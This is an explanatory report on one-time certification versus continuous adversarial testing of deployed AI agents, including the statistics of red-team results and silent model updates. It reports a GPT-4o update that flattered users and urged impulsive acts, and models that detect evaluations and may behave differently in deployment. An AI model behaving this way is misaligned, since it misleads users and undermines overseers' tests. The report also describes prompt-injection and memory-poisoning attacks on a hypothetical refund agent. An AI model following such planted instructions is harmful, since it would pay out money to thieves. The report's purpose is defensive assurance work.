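# Continuous Adversarial Testing and One-Time Certification of Deployed AI Agents

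## Certifying an agent once and testing it continually

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service, with limited human direction. The companies that sell agents, and the customers and regulators who have to trust them, want some assurance about how an agent will behave in use. One way to get it is one-time certification, also called point-in-time certification. An examiner studies the agent once, usually at release, and certifies that it met stated requirements, and everyone relies on that judgement afterwards. The other way is continuous adversarial testing, in which testers keep trying to make the deployed agent fail, on a schedule or whenever something changes. Most regimes in use combine the two, in proportions that vary a lot by industry.

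### A refund agent and its parts

The word "agent" has no settled definition, as Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, told the US government in March. NIST, the US standards agency, usefully describes an agent in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and lets it decide how to use them. NIST limited its questions to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves.

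Suppose an online shop runs a system that reads customers' email and issues refunds. It counts as an agent because it can move money out of the shop's account, whereas a chatbot that only explained the refund policy would not. The shop rents the model from a large developer and sets out its refund policy in a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions to the model. Tools let the model open the mailbox, look up orders and call the payment service. Memory holds notes from earlier conversations, such as a note that two of a customer's parcels have gone missing. Filters scan incoming mail and outgoing replies for problems. Permissions limit what the agent can do, whatever the model decides. For example, they might allow refunds of up to $100, and only to the card used for the purchase.

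Everything in that list except the model is called the harness. (Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the software that runs the model step by step, and counts the tools and the surrounding computer environment as separate layers.) The harness determines how much harm a mistake does. Anthropic gives the example of a model that falls for the same trick twice, with different consequences because the first time it is in a sealed environment with few tools and the second time it has access to a store of passwords.

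*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for evaluating whole AI systems, uses invented numbers to work through an example of a refund agent much like the shop's. In the first round of tests, 3 of 20 notes planted in the agent's reading material get it to request a refund above its limit. The company then puts an independent check on its own server, where the model cannot alter it. Planted notes still produce oversized requests, but none of 60 forced attempts ends in a payment, though this result cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 6%. The model is still as susceptible to planted notes as before, and a certificate for the model alone would have missed both the problem and the repair.

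### Why monitoring is not testing

The planted notes are a case of prompt injection, in which text makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker can type the text to the agent directly. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides it in material the agent reads while doing its job, such as a web page, a document or tool output. A thief might send the shop a complaint and attach a PDF invoice containing a line, in white letters on a white page, stating that a manager has approved a refund and that the agent should pay it now. No employee sees the line, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as everything else, and Anthropic concedes that an agent has "no reliable way" to tell injected instructions from legitimate content. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's signals-intelligence agency and its Five Eyes partners,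 describes the same attack in which phishing emails cause an email-reading agent to download malware.

Now suppose the shop logs every refund, and an alarm sounds when the daily total looks odd. This is monitoring, which means observing a system's ordinary use without attacking it. If March passes without an alarm, the filters may have stopped every poisoned invoice, nobody may have sent one, or somebody may have sent a dozen for $40 each, too little to make the total look odd. The shop can't tell from the log which of these happened, because monitoring detects only the attacks that happen to arrive and set off the alarm. A tester who sends the agent fifty poisoned invoices knows how many attacks there were and can count how many worked.

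The problem is worse when an attack takes effect after a delay. Anthropic describes memory poisoning, in which an agent saves a misleading "fact" from a document and acts on it much later. By then the document has passed the filters, and the action looks like ordinary reasoning from trusted notes. For example, if an email from February leads an agent to issue a refund in May, a monitor watching refunds is unlikely to trace the refund back to the email.

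The word "monitoring" is used in different ways. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) counts any measurement after deployment as monitoring, including evaluation. By that definition, the fifty invoices are monitoring too. The Australian agency's advice to organisations, as reported in GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, lists continuous monitoring separately from regular red teaming (attacks by friendly testers) and adversarial testing. The narrower usage is more helpful because a company can monitor an agent extensively without doing any red teaming or adversarial testing.

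Even a company that can afford more testing still needs monitoring, because real customers do things that no tester thought of. Rao and colleagues point out that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in deployment. Only observing real use can show what the agent does to real people, including harm that involves no attacker.

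### Three ways an approval goes out of date

Changes made after the examination can invalidate what an examiner established about the refund agent. Such changes are generally called drift, and there are three quite different kinds.

The system itself can change. The shop knows when it swaps the model or rewrites the prompt, but the developer may also update a hosted model without telling anyone. Outside tools, such as a delivery company's parcel lookup service, can change in the same way. Anthropic warns that a remotely hosted tool that was harmless when approved can start returning manipulated answers whenever its operator chooses. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, list more ordinary causes with a similar effect, such as expired permissions and out-of-date search indexes. The agent's output can still look plausible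 in all of these cases.

An agent's use or surroundings can also change while its components stay the same. The shop starts selling to businesses, and supplier invoices begin arriving in the mailbox that used to receive only complaints about shoes. The model, prompt and tools have not changed, but the agent is now a much more attractive target. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that moves from testing code on one machine to pushing it into a repository. Its components and list of tools can remain unchanged, so a check that only compares components will miss the difference.

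Finally, attackers learn new methods. If somebody publishes a phrasing that gets past the shop's brand of filter, an agent that resisted every known attack in January can be vulnerable in June, even though the shop has changed nothing. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) makes this argument against the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. According to the paper, a certificate under the act attests that the manufacturer followed a process and that the product had no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it was assessed, but people keep discovering new ones. Attackers' financial incentives can also change. In March 2026 Anthropic judged that most attackers still earned more from phishing and ransomware than from attacking agents, and expected that to change as companies gave agents access to more valuable things.

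These kinds of drift can overlap. For example, an agent might save a line from a customer's email to memory and later treat it as a rule. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* counts such a case as a change in both the system and its surroundings. The distinction is still useful because each kind of drift needs a different detection method. A change log can catch a new component if the supplier announces it, and monitoring can catch new kinds of mail. But the shop can only find out that attackers have improved by attacking its own agent with the new methods or waiting until someone else does.

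### Four activities under one name

Srivastava separates continuous assurance into four activities, which run at different speeds and establish different things, and explicitly rejects the idea of a machine that reruns every test around the clock. The last column applies the four activities to the shop.

| Activity | When | What it establishes | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | When evidence or an authorisation reaches its end date | Whether both are still current | Someone rereads the approval before it lapses |
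| Continuous monitoring | From continuous or daily to monthly, by risk | Whether a signal has crossed a preset threshold | The alarm on daily refund totals |
| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly, by risk | Whether safeguards and monitors still work under realistic failure | Testers send poisoned invoices and see whether the alarm sounds |
| Event-triggered reassessment | After a changed component, an incident, a near miss, drift or wider powers | Whether particular evidence still holds | The developer replaces the model, and the shop repeats the tests that relied on it |

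Only the scheduled challenge involves any attacks. Srivastava notes in a table that monitoring "does not show that controls work." For the riskiest systems, the suggested schedule is a daily check of the signals, a monthly retest of the safeguards and an authorisation that lapses after at most 90 days. The safest systems get one retest a year.

Each piece of evidence carries a record of the exact configuration that produced it and the components it depends on, so that a small change does not void all the evidence. In the invented refund example, a minor edit to the prompt voids nothing. A major model update voids the evidence that oversized refunds fail, but not the test of how fast the alarm sounds, because that test never depended on the model. These rules are sensible, but Srivastava acknowledges that they do not count minor edits, twenty of which may add up to a major one.

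A second difficulty is that most of the events that trigger a reassessment happen inside the company or to it. An outsider publishing a better attack does not trigger one unless someone classifies it as drift. The scheme therefore relies almost entirely on the scheduled challenge to keep up with attackers, which works only if the testers bring new attacks each time. There is no evidence yet that the whole scheme works. Srivastava calls the cadences illustrative and sets out seven hypotheses for others to test.

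### The case for each regime

The best argument for one-time certification is that it gives an examiner several months with a system that doesn't change. The examiner can read the code, interview the staff, check who can raise the refund limit, and trace a strange result to its cause. A weekly round of attacks leaves little time for any of that. The scope of certification is also fixed, so both sides know in advance what the agent must do to pass, and neither can change the requirements after seeing the results.

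A fixed scope makes it possible to compare two shops' agents, because both faced the same requirements. Results are much harder to compare when testers change their attacks every month, even for a single agent. If fewer attacks succeed in May than in April, the agent may have improved, or April's testers may have been more skilled.

Certification also serves a legal purpose. A seller needs to know on a particular day whether it may sell, and a court or an insurer will later want a dated, signed document. Levy and Berger describe what happened without one at a large aerospace company. Its legal department had built its own agent and begun to trust it with sensitive work before somebody asked how anyone would notice if it stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert. Nobody could answer. A certificate would not have repaired the agent, but a decent certification process would have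 required the company to name a responsible person before the agent handled anything sensitive.

The main argument for continuous testing is that it provides evidence about the agent customers are using now. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, concludes that evaluation cannot be a gate that a system passes once before release, since the same system may return different scores on different days. Continuous testing also finds weaknesses sooner. If a weakness is equally likely to appear on any day, and the next test is sure to catch it, the average wait is half the gap between tests, or six months for yearly tests and about two weeks for monthly ones. Real tests miss some weaknesses, so the waits are longer, but testing more often still shortens them.

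Levy and Berger note that frequent checks find faults sooner but add cost and false alarms, and that an AI auditor can drift just like the agents it audits. Repeated checks also do not necessarily include attacks. Levy and Berger's own scheduled checks test whether sources are reachable, whether tools return the right fields and whether the output has the right form. An agent that followed the instructions in every poisoned invoice it received could pass all of these checks every time.

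*Certifying Ghosts* proposes certifying that a product is under continuous defence, with an AI agent repeatedly probing it using current attack methods, rather than that it was secure on a given date. The paper calls this the only claim that stays true as attackers change their methods. That may be so, but it stays true partly because it is a weaker claim. A shop could enrol on Monday morning and lose money to a poisoned invoice that afternoon, and the certificate would still be accurate. A buyer who wants to know whether the agent resists poisoned invoices learns only that it is under continuous defence.

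The two regimes also conflict. When testers find a vulnerability and the company patches it, the agent is no longer the one the examiner approved. Srivastava's rule is that every repair is a new claim and needs its own evidence. Applying that rule strictly to a full certificate could punish the company for fixing problems, while applying it loosely leaves the certificate describing an agent that nobody runs any more.

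*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a compromise called live certification. The certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users reach the system. If one of them changes materially, the certificate's status drops until someone reviews the change. The general approach seems right, but what counts as a material change is unsettled, and according to the paper there is no consensus on what should trigger a new certification. Existing research offers limited help. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, and found that 105 were mainly about behaviour and only 14 were mainly about whether a result stays valid over time. These counts do not measure the papers' quality, but they suggest that researchers have paid more attention to behaviour than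 to whether results stay valid.

### Five questions for any regime

Labels such as "certified" and "continuously tested" reveal little about an actual regime. The answers to five questions reveal more.

- What do the examiners check? It might be the model, the whole agent with its harness, or only the company's procedures.
- When do they check it, and what makes them come back?
- Who are they? Srivastava's scale of independence runs from the team that built the system, through separate staff in the same company, to an outside party with no commercial stake in the result.
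- Which version did they examine, and can anyone show that customers get the same one?
- What follows a failure? The shop may have to fix the agent and retest it, run it with smaller powers, or switch it off. It may also have to do nothing at all.

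## What one passed test shows, and what repeated tests add

Suppose testers send the shop's refund agent 300 poisoned invoices before launch, and it pays none of them. The agent may still have a weakness that the testers happened to miss. If it fails on a share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, and lower when p is higher, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For n clean attempts, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

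Tighter bounds require many more attempts. Srivastava calculates that bounding the failure rate below 10% takes 29 clean attempts, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. A single failure in 300 attempts would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. For 60 clean attempts, this method gives a limit of 4.9%, while Srivastava's refund example gives 6% because it uses a stricter, two-sided calculation.

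A 1% bound on the failure rate applies only to occasions like the ones in the test, such as the arrival of a poisoned invoice. If a shop's agent receives 10,000 poisoned invoices a day, the bound allows about 100 failures a day, and lowering it to one failure a day would take about 30,000 test attempts without a failure. If only ten of the shop's 10,000 daily emails are poisoned, the 1% bound allows one failure every ten days.

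The true rate may be far below the bound. But an agent that fails 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of completing 300 attempts without a failure.

### Attackers who try again

An attacker needs only one success. If each try works with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent tries works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.5%, that chance is 5% for ten tries, 39% for 100 and 99% for 1,000. A thief can send 1,000 emails for almost nothing, so even a low failure rate per attempt can make a successful attack nearly certain.

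Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, which is rarely true of real attempts. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a blog post from the NIST centre that tests AI models, the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25 tries at each task. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 tries would almost always have produced at least one success. The average conceals wide differences in difficulty between the tasks.

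Dependence between trials also weakens a clean result. Suppose the 300 invoices were ten tricks in 30 wordings each, and all the wordings of a trick succeed or fail together. The shop then has only ten independent observations, and the upper bound is 26%. Similarly, Singh (2026) points out in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that an agent's correlated actions within one episode do not count as extra independent trials. Singh also proves that no such bound covers an attack that begins only after the assessment ends.

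Another weakness of a fixed test set is that it stays the same while the attacker learns. A thief might start with a 0.5% chance of success that rises by half a percentage point after each failure, because each reply from the agent reveals something about its filters. That thief would have a 66% chance of getting through within 20 tries, compared with about 10% for someone who sends the same invoice 20 times with a 0.5% chance each time. Once the thief finds a wording that works reliably, every later invoice will contain it, so its share of the test set is irrelevant, even if that share is only one invoice in 200.

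This is why testers need to adapt too. When CAISI and British colleagues wrote attacks specifically for one model, the success rate rose from 11% to 81% on tasks they had held back. An attacker can do some of this practice on other models, since some families of attack carry over, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

### How long a new fault lasts

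Repeated tests can find faults that did not exist at launch. Suppose the shop tests every T days, a fault is equally likely to appear at any moment, and each test catches it with probability d. The average wait until the next test is T/2. The number of tests that miss the fault before one catches it averages 1/d − 1, and each miss adds T days. The mean delay is therefore

T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2).

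| Time between tests | Each test is certain to catch the fault | Each test has a 50% chance | Each test has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 10.5 days | 66.5 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 45 days | 285 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 135 days | 855 days |

A quarterly test that is certain to catch the fault finds it after 45 days on average, and one with a 50% chance takes 135 days. Testing more often can't fully make up for poor tests. A weekly test with a 10% chance of catching the fault takes longer on average than the quarterly test that always catches it, and would need a chance of about 14% to match it.

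With a fixed number of attempts, though, it is usually better to spread them out. Suppose the shop can run 1,300 attempts a quarter, and a new fault lets 0.5% of them through. One big quarterly test will almost certainly catch the fault, after an average of about 46 days. If the shop instead runs thirteen weekly tests of 100 attempts, each has only a 39% chance of catching the fault, but the average time to find it falls to about 14 days.

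These averages assume that each weekly test has a new chance of finding a fault that earlier tests missed. If the shop replays the same 100 invoices and none of them triggers the fault, d is zero and the tests will never find it. Weekly replays are still useful for detecting when a previously fixed fault has returned.

### The price of noticing a small change

One successful attack is enough to reveal a new vulnerability, but showing that the failure rate has changed is much harder, because the number of successes also varies by chance. If the rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the average number of successes in a round of 300 attempts rises from 1.5 to 3, which is too small a difference to support much of a conclusion.

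The standard calculation fixes two error rates. The shop might want an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling (the test's power) and accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when nothing has changed. The number of attempts needed in each period is then about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For 0.5% and 1% this comes to about 4,700 attempts before the change and another 4,700 after it. A jump from 0.5% to 5% would take only about 200 in each period, while a rise to 0.75% would take about 15,600. The squared difference at the bottom of the formula is responsible: halving the change to be detected roughly quadruples the work, other things being equal.

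Singh gives a more extreme example from a simulation of cooperating robots, where the event being counted occurred in 45% of the reference runs. Ruling out a rate one percentage point higher would take about 22,900 trials on average, but the experiment had allotted 40. A team that runs a few hundred attempts a month should therefore report only large changes.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the shop runs an independent test each week at the 5% level, and the agent never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%, and the shop should expect two or three. Staff who investigate those alarms and find nothing will soon stop investigating. The shop could keep the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5% by dividing the 5% level by 52, which means requiring much stronger evidence each week. But it would then need about 10,200 attempts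 a week instead of 4,700 to detect the doubling.

Repeatedly checking a growing set of results is no safer. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value (the usual measure of how surprising a result would be if nothing were wrong) is certain to get a significant result eventually, even when nothing is wrong.

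### Statistics that allow repeated looks

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for one look at the data, at a sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true rate. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that this guarantee is stronger because it covers all sample sizes together, while an ordinary interval's guarantee covers each sample size separately. With a confidence sequence, the shop can check the results after every invoice and stop whenever it likes.

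*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing claims about the inner workings of models, gives a simple way to build an interval that stays valid however often the results are checked. It divides the 5% allowance for error among all possible looks, giving the nth look a share proportional to 1/n². The first look gets about 3 percentage points, the second about 0.8, and the infinite series adds up to 5. After 300 attempts, the interval extends 16 percentage points either side of the observed rate, against 8 for the same method with a single planned look. An interval that wide can't distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1%. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) derives sharper versions, including one that narrows when results vary little, as they do when failures are rare.

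A related method, testing by betting, suits rare failures better. Suppose the shop wants to show that its agent fails less than 1% of the time. A tester starts with an imaginary dollar and, before each attempt, bets that the agent will resist, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly 1%. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty, no matter when the player chooses to stop. So if the tester reaches $20, the shop can reject a failure rate of 1% or more with the usual 5% risk of error.

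Singh analyses a certification rule of this form. If the shop hopes that the true rate is about 0.1%, each clean attempt multiplies the stake by 0.999/0.99, a gain of just under 1%, and each failure divides it by ten. The stake reaches $20 after 332 clean attempts in a row, while a test with one planned look needs 299. The shop therefore needs only 33 more attempts to be free to look at the results at any time. A failure doesn't end the test, since about 255 further clean attempts recover the loss.

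The same game works as an alarm if the tester reverses the bet and wagers that the failure rate has risen above a tolerated 0.5%. If the odds are set for a rate of 1%, each successful attack doubles the stake and each blocked one shrinks it by 0.5%. The alarm goes off when the stake reaches $20, which takes somewhat more than 1,500 attempts on average if the rate is 1% from the start. This is fewer than 4,700 partly because the alarm compares the rate with a fixed limit instead of an uncertain earlier measurement.

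If the agent fails only at the tolerated rate for a year, or 15,600 attempts, the stake will typically fall far below a hundredth of a cent. A fault that appears then will take a very long time to raise it to $20. Zhou and colleagues address this by splitting the original dollar among bets that start at different times, so that some of the money has not yet been bet when the fault appears.

Agents that change during the test need even more care. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which deals with services that look up documents to answer questions, proposes an alarm that stays valid however often the operator changes the system. One condition is that the operator must fix the configuration and the bet before the next question arrives. Otherwise, the operator could wait for a bad result and then claim that the bet had been on something else. These methods are still new to professional assessors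 of AI systems. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that nobody had applied them to assessing governance evidence.

Passing an attack test does not prove that a system is safe. Zhou and colleagues stress that one confirmed weakness shows a system is not robust, while a pass shows only that this particular auditor did not find one. In their simulations, they planted a weakness in a system's chemistry answers. Auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often passed the faulty system, while an auditor who knew where to look could expose the weakness in as few as 15 to 25 questions. They also prove that an auditor can declare a failure as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but can't usefully declare a pass until all the agreed cases have been tested.

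Searching for weaknesses also cannot measure how often the agent fails in ordinary use, because testers deliberately pick hard cases. The shop needs two sets of attempts, one drawn at random to estimate the failure rate and one in which skilled testers try whatever they like.

### Comparing two versions on the same requests

When the shop updates its agent, it can run the old and new versions on the same saved requests and count the differences. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for weighing a deployed AI system's value against its costs and risks, define a drift statistic for this purpose:

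D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)].

Here x is a request drawn from the agent's normal work, and g is the type of outcome a version chooses, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. The shop estimates D from a fixed collection of past requests, called a regression set. If 20 of 1,000 requests end differently, D is 2%.

The statistic can detect changes that totals miss. Suppose that ten of those 20 customers used to get a refund and are now refused, and the other ten used to be refused and now get one. The total is unchanged, so an alarm on the daily number of refunds would probably not go off, but D shows that individual decisions have changed. It does not show whether the changes were good. An update may have corrected mistakes, so Abbas and colleagues treat a nonzero value as a list of requests to inspect.

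They also acknowledge that D can't detect a change in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. For example, D registers no change if the old version refunded $40 and the new one refunds $90, or if a polite reply now misstates the returns policy. They recommend scoring correctness separately.

Three more limitations follow from the definition. An attack that is missing from the saved requests can't affect the result, which is one reason to also test each update on fresh material, as Abbas and colleagues advise. Small changes can also add up, so twenty updates that each alter 1% of outcomes could leave the agent differing from the original on as many as 20% of requests. Many models also give varying answers to the same request, so two runs of the same version may differ. The shop should run the old version twice to learn how much of D is noise.

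Even if D = 0 on 300 independently chosen requests, meaning that each request ended the same way in both versions, the two versions could still differ on up to about 1% of all requests, by the rule of three.

### Does mathematics rule out one-time certification?

More attempts can tighten the bound on a failure rate, but Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) that there is a limit no number of attempts could remove. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to conclude that any policy for blocking adversarial prompts will miss some of them. The journal version (Vassilev, 2026) appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May, and NIST announced it in June as support for moving from a "one and done" security model to continuous monitoring and updating.

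The proof uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, which concerns the shortest computer program that can print a given string. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but most long strings have none much shorter than themselves. Suppose a checker that accepts only true statements could prove, for some large number n, that a particular string needs a program longer than n. A short program could then search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one that proves this about a string, and print that string. This program would be much shorter than n, which contradicts the proof that the string needs a longer one. So for large n the checker can never prove that a particular string needs a program longer than n, although this is true of many strings.

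Vassilev applies this to the set of prompts that a policy blocks. The main theorem assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. Vassilev argues that the blocked set is infinite because anyone can pad a forbidden prompt with harmless text. It follows that there is some true statement about a blocked prompt that the checker cannot prove.

The conclusion "will evade any policy" does not follow from this. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints the prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. By Vassilev's own definition, the policy already blocks the prompts in the proof. The theorem would also be true of a filter that rejected every email, which would be useless to the shop but which no prompt would evade.

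Real models accept a limited amount of text at once, so the number of possible prompts is finite. In principle, a complete list of prompts with the right verdict beside each would be a perfect filter. Vassilev correctly observes that Earth lacks the resources to test every prompt that fits. This limit is important, but it is practical rather than logical. Vassilev offers a second theorem for the finite case, but one branch of its proof covers a situation in which the statement in question is false, so the checker is right not to accept it.

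Even if the conclusion were sound, it would only establish that an evading prompt exists. It gives no failure rate and no method for finding the prompt, as Vassilev says, so the shop can't use it to decide whether to test weekly or yearly. It would also apply equally after every update, because an enlarged set of rules is still finite. The theorem would rule out only a certificate of resistance to every possible prompt, which no finite test could justify anyway.

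The practical advice is better than the proof. Vassilev recommends searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the policy to cover them. In its announcement, NIST also recommends limiting the damage and recovering quickly when an attack gets through, and concedes that the approach "will not completely solve the problem". The stated aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. Only measuring prices and skill can show whether continuous testing achieves that. The advice on limiting damage depends least on the result. For example, if the payment server refuses any refund above $100, even a thief who finds the perfect wording gets at most $100 at a time.

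## Hosted models that change under the same name

The shop's refund agent can start behaving differently even if nobody at the shop changes it. The shop rents its model through an API, a connection its software uses to send each request, along with the name of a model, to the developer's computers. That name is often an alias, which the developer can switch to a newer snapshot (a fixed version of the model) at any time. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) followed one alias, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A shop that tested its agent on the first of these releases and never changed its own code would have ended up running a different model.

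Where the developer offers dated snapshots, requesting one fixes the model version, but not how the provider runs it. The provider can still send requests to different servers, add a filter, rewrite its own system prompt, or allow less computing time per answer. It can also store the model's numbers with fewer bits (quantization), which saves money but may change some answers. Servers also sometimes malfunction, which can change answers too.

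Where the shop rents the model also matters. Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default when it serves OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's own API doesn't apply the same filter. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, publishes the precision at which it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b, while its competitor Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same model.

Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent if it affects behaviour and no public notice ties it to a named version and a date. By this definition, a new filter can be a silent update even if the model is unchanged.

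The best-known early measurements come from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who in 2023 compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of its code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as failure even when the code was fine. Much of the fall therefore came from a change in format rather than a loss of ability. The format change could still cause problems for the shop, because a payment service that expects a bare refund request may reject one wrapped in formatting marks.

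The 2023 comparison was explicitly between different versions, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes. It shows how much can change when an alias moves to another version, but not whether a fixed snapshot stays the same. Later papers sometimes cite the result as evidence of silent change. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), for example, wrongly describes the drop as happening "without any version change".

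### What outsiders can verify

Abraham and Bucknall scored seven hosts, and nine developers that sell access to their own models, on what they disclose about changes after release. The scorecard has 29 questions on seven topics, including version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations, plus four more questions for hosts only. One person did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and linked every score to a quoted passage. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies separately, so the study did not measure how closely two raters would agree.

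The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. However, Meta's API was partly behind a waiting list at the time, which limited what the rater could check.

| What the developer does | Developers out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Puts version or date identifiers in its API | 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
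| Documents a snapshot that customers can ask for by name | 5 |
| Permits outside benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 |
| Publishes a central map from aliases to snapshots | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot behind a safety evaluation | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider tie a served response to its evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

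Changelogs cover launches and prices well but changes to existing models poorly. Abraham and Bucknall say in one place that four developers document such changes and in another that three do. None of the seven developers that also run a chatbot discloses which model snapshot the chatbot uses.

The second-last row of the table matters most for certification. An examiner who relies on a published safety report needs a chain of custody, a checkable link between the system that was tested and the one users get. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores. Anthropic comes closest to providing the link. It states that it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, although some of its figures for dangerous capabilities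 are the highest results across several internal versions. Outsiders must still take Anthropic's word that the model answering a request is the one it names.

The scorecard measures what outsiders can confirm. A company with a low score may have excellent internal records, and none of this shows that any company serves something other than what it tested. But better links between what was tested and what is served are clearly possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each deployment with a hash (a code computed from its files) and keeps old versions available. A tester who records the hash can request exactly the same files a year later. The tester still has to trust Replicate to run the files it names, but that is a much narrower assumption.

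Contracts also limit outside testing. Six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either outright or through clauses against building competing products. Cohere, which has no chatbot to score, has the highest score as a percentage of the points available to it, but its terms are among the most explicit in forbidding benchmarking. An outsider may therefore find a great deal of information about Cohere's models but breach the contract by testing whether it is accurate.

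### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a bad update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the model with a new version under the same name. The new version's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive acts. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch.

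Automated evaluations of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. The safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing that risk for some time. The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who reported after talking to the model that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, relying on the evaluation results and the user comparison.

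By Sunday 27 April, three days after the rollout began, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

Three days was fast, and it helped that the change reached everyone at once and was obvious in ordinary conversation. OpenAI's explanation of the cause also matters to anyone who certifies components separately. Several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they made the model sycophantic.

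### Faults that took a month to find

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults later that year in the computers that serve Claude, none of which involved a new model. On 5 August the routing system began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

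A misconfiguration on 25 August made some models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A software change at about the same time exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next word. A workaround from the previous December had been hiding the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

Users noticed the fault before Anthropic's tests detected it. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change. Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September, thirty days after the fault began. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits "detailed community reports" with helping to isolate the bugs.

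The evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a run affected by a fault could still end in a correct answer. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The three faults produced different symptoms on different machines, which made the complaints look random.

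A test suite could also have missed the fault by chance. If 0.8% of requests go wrong independently, a suite of 100 test requests has a 45% chance of containing none of them. The real chance of missing the fault may have been higher because the routing was "sticky". A conversation that started on the right server tended to stay there, so a tester who kept one conversation open could have run the whole suite without meeting the fault. Two customers using the same named model could also have seen quite different error rates in August, depending on where they rented it. Amazon's service misrouted at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and Google's fewer than 0.0004%.

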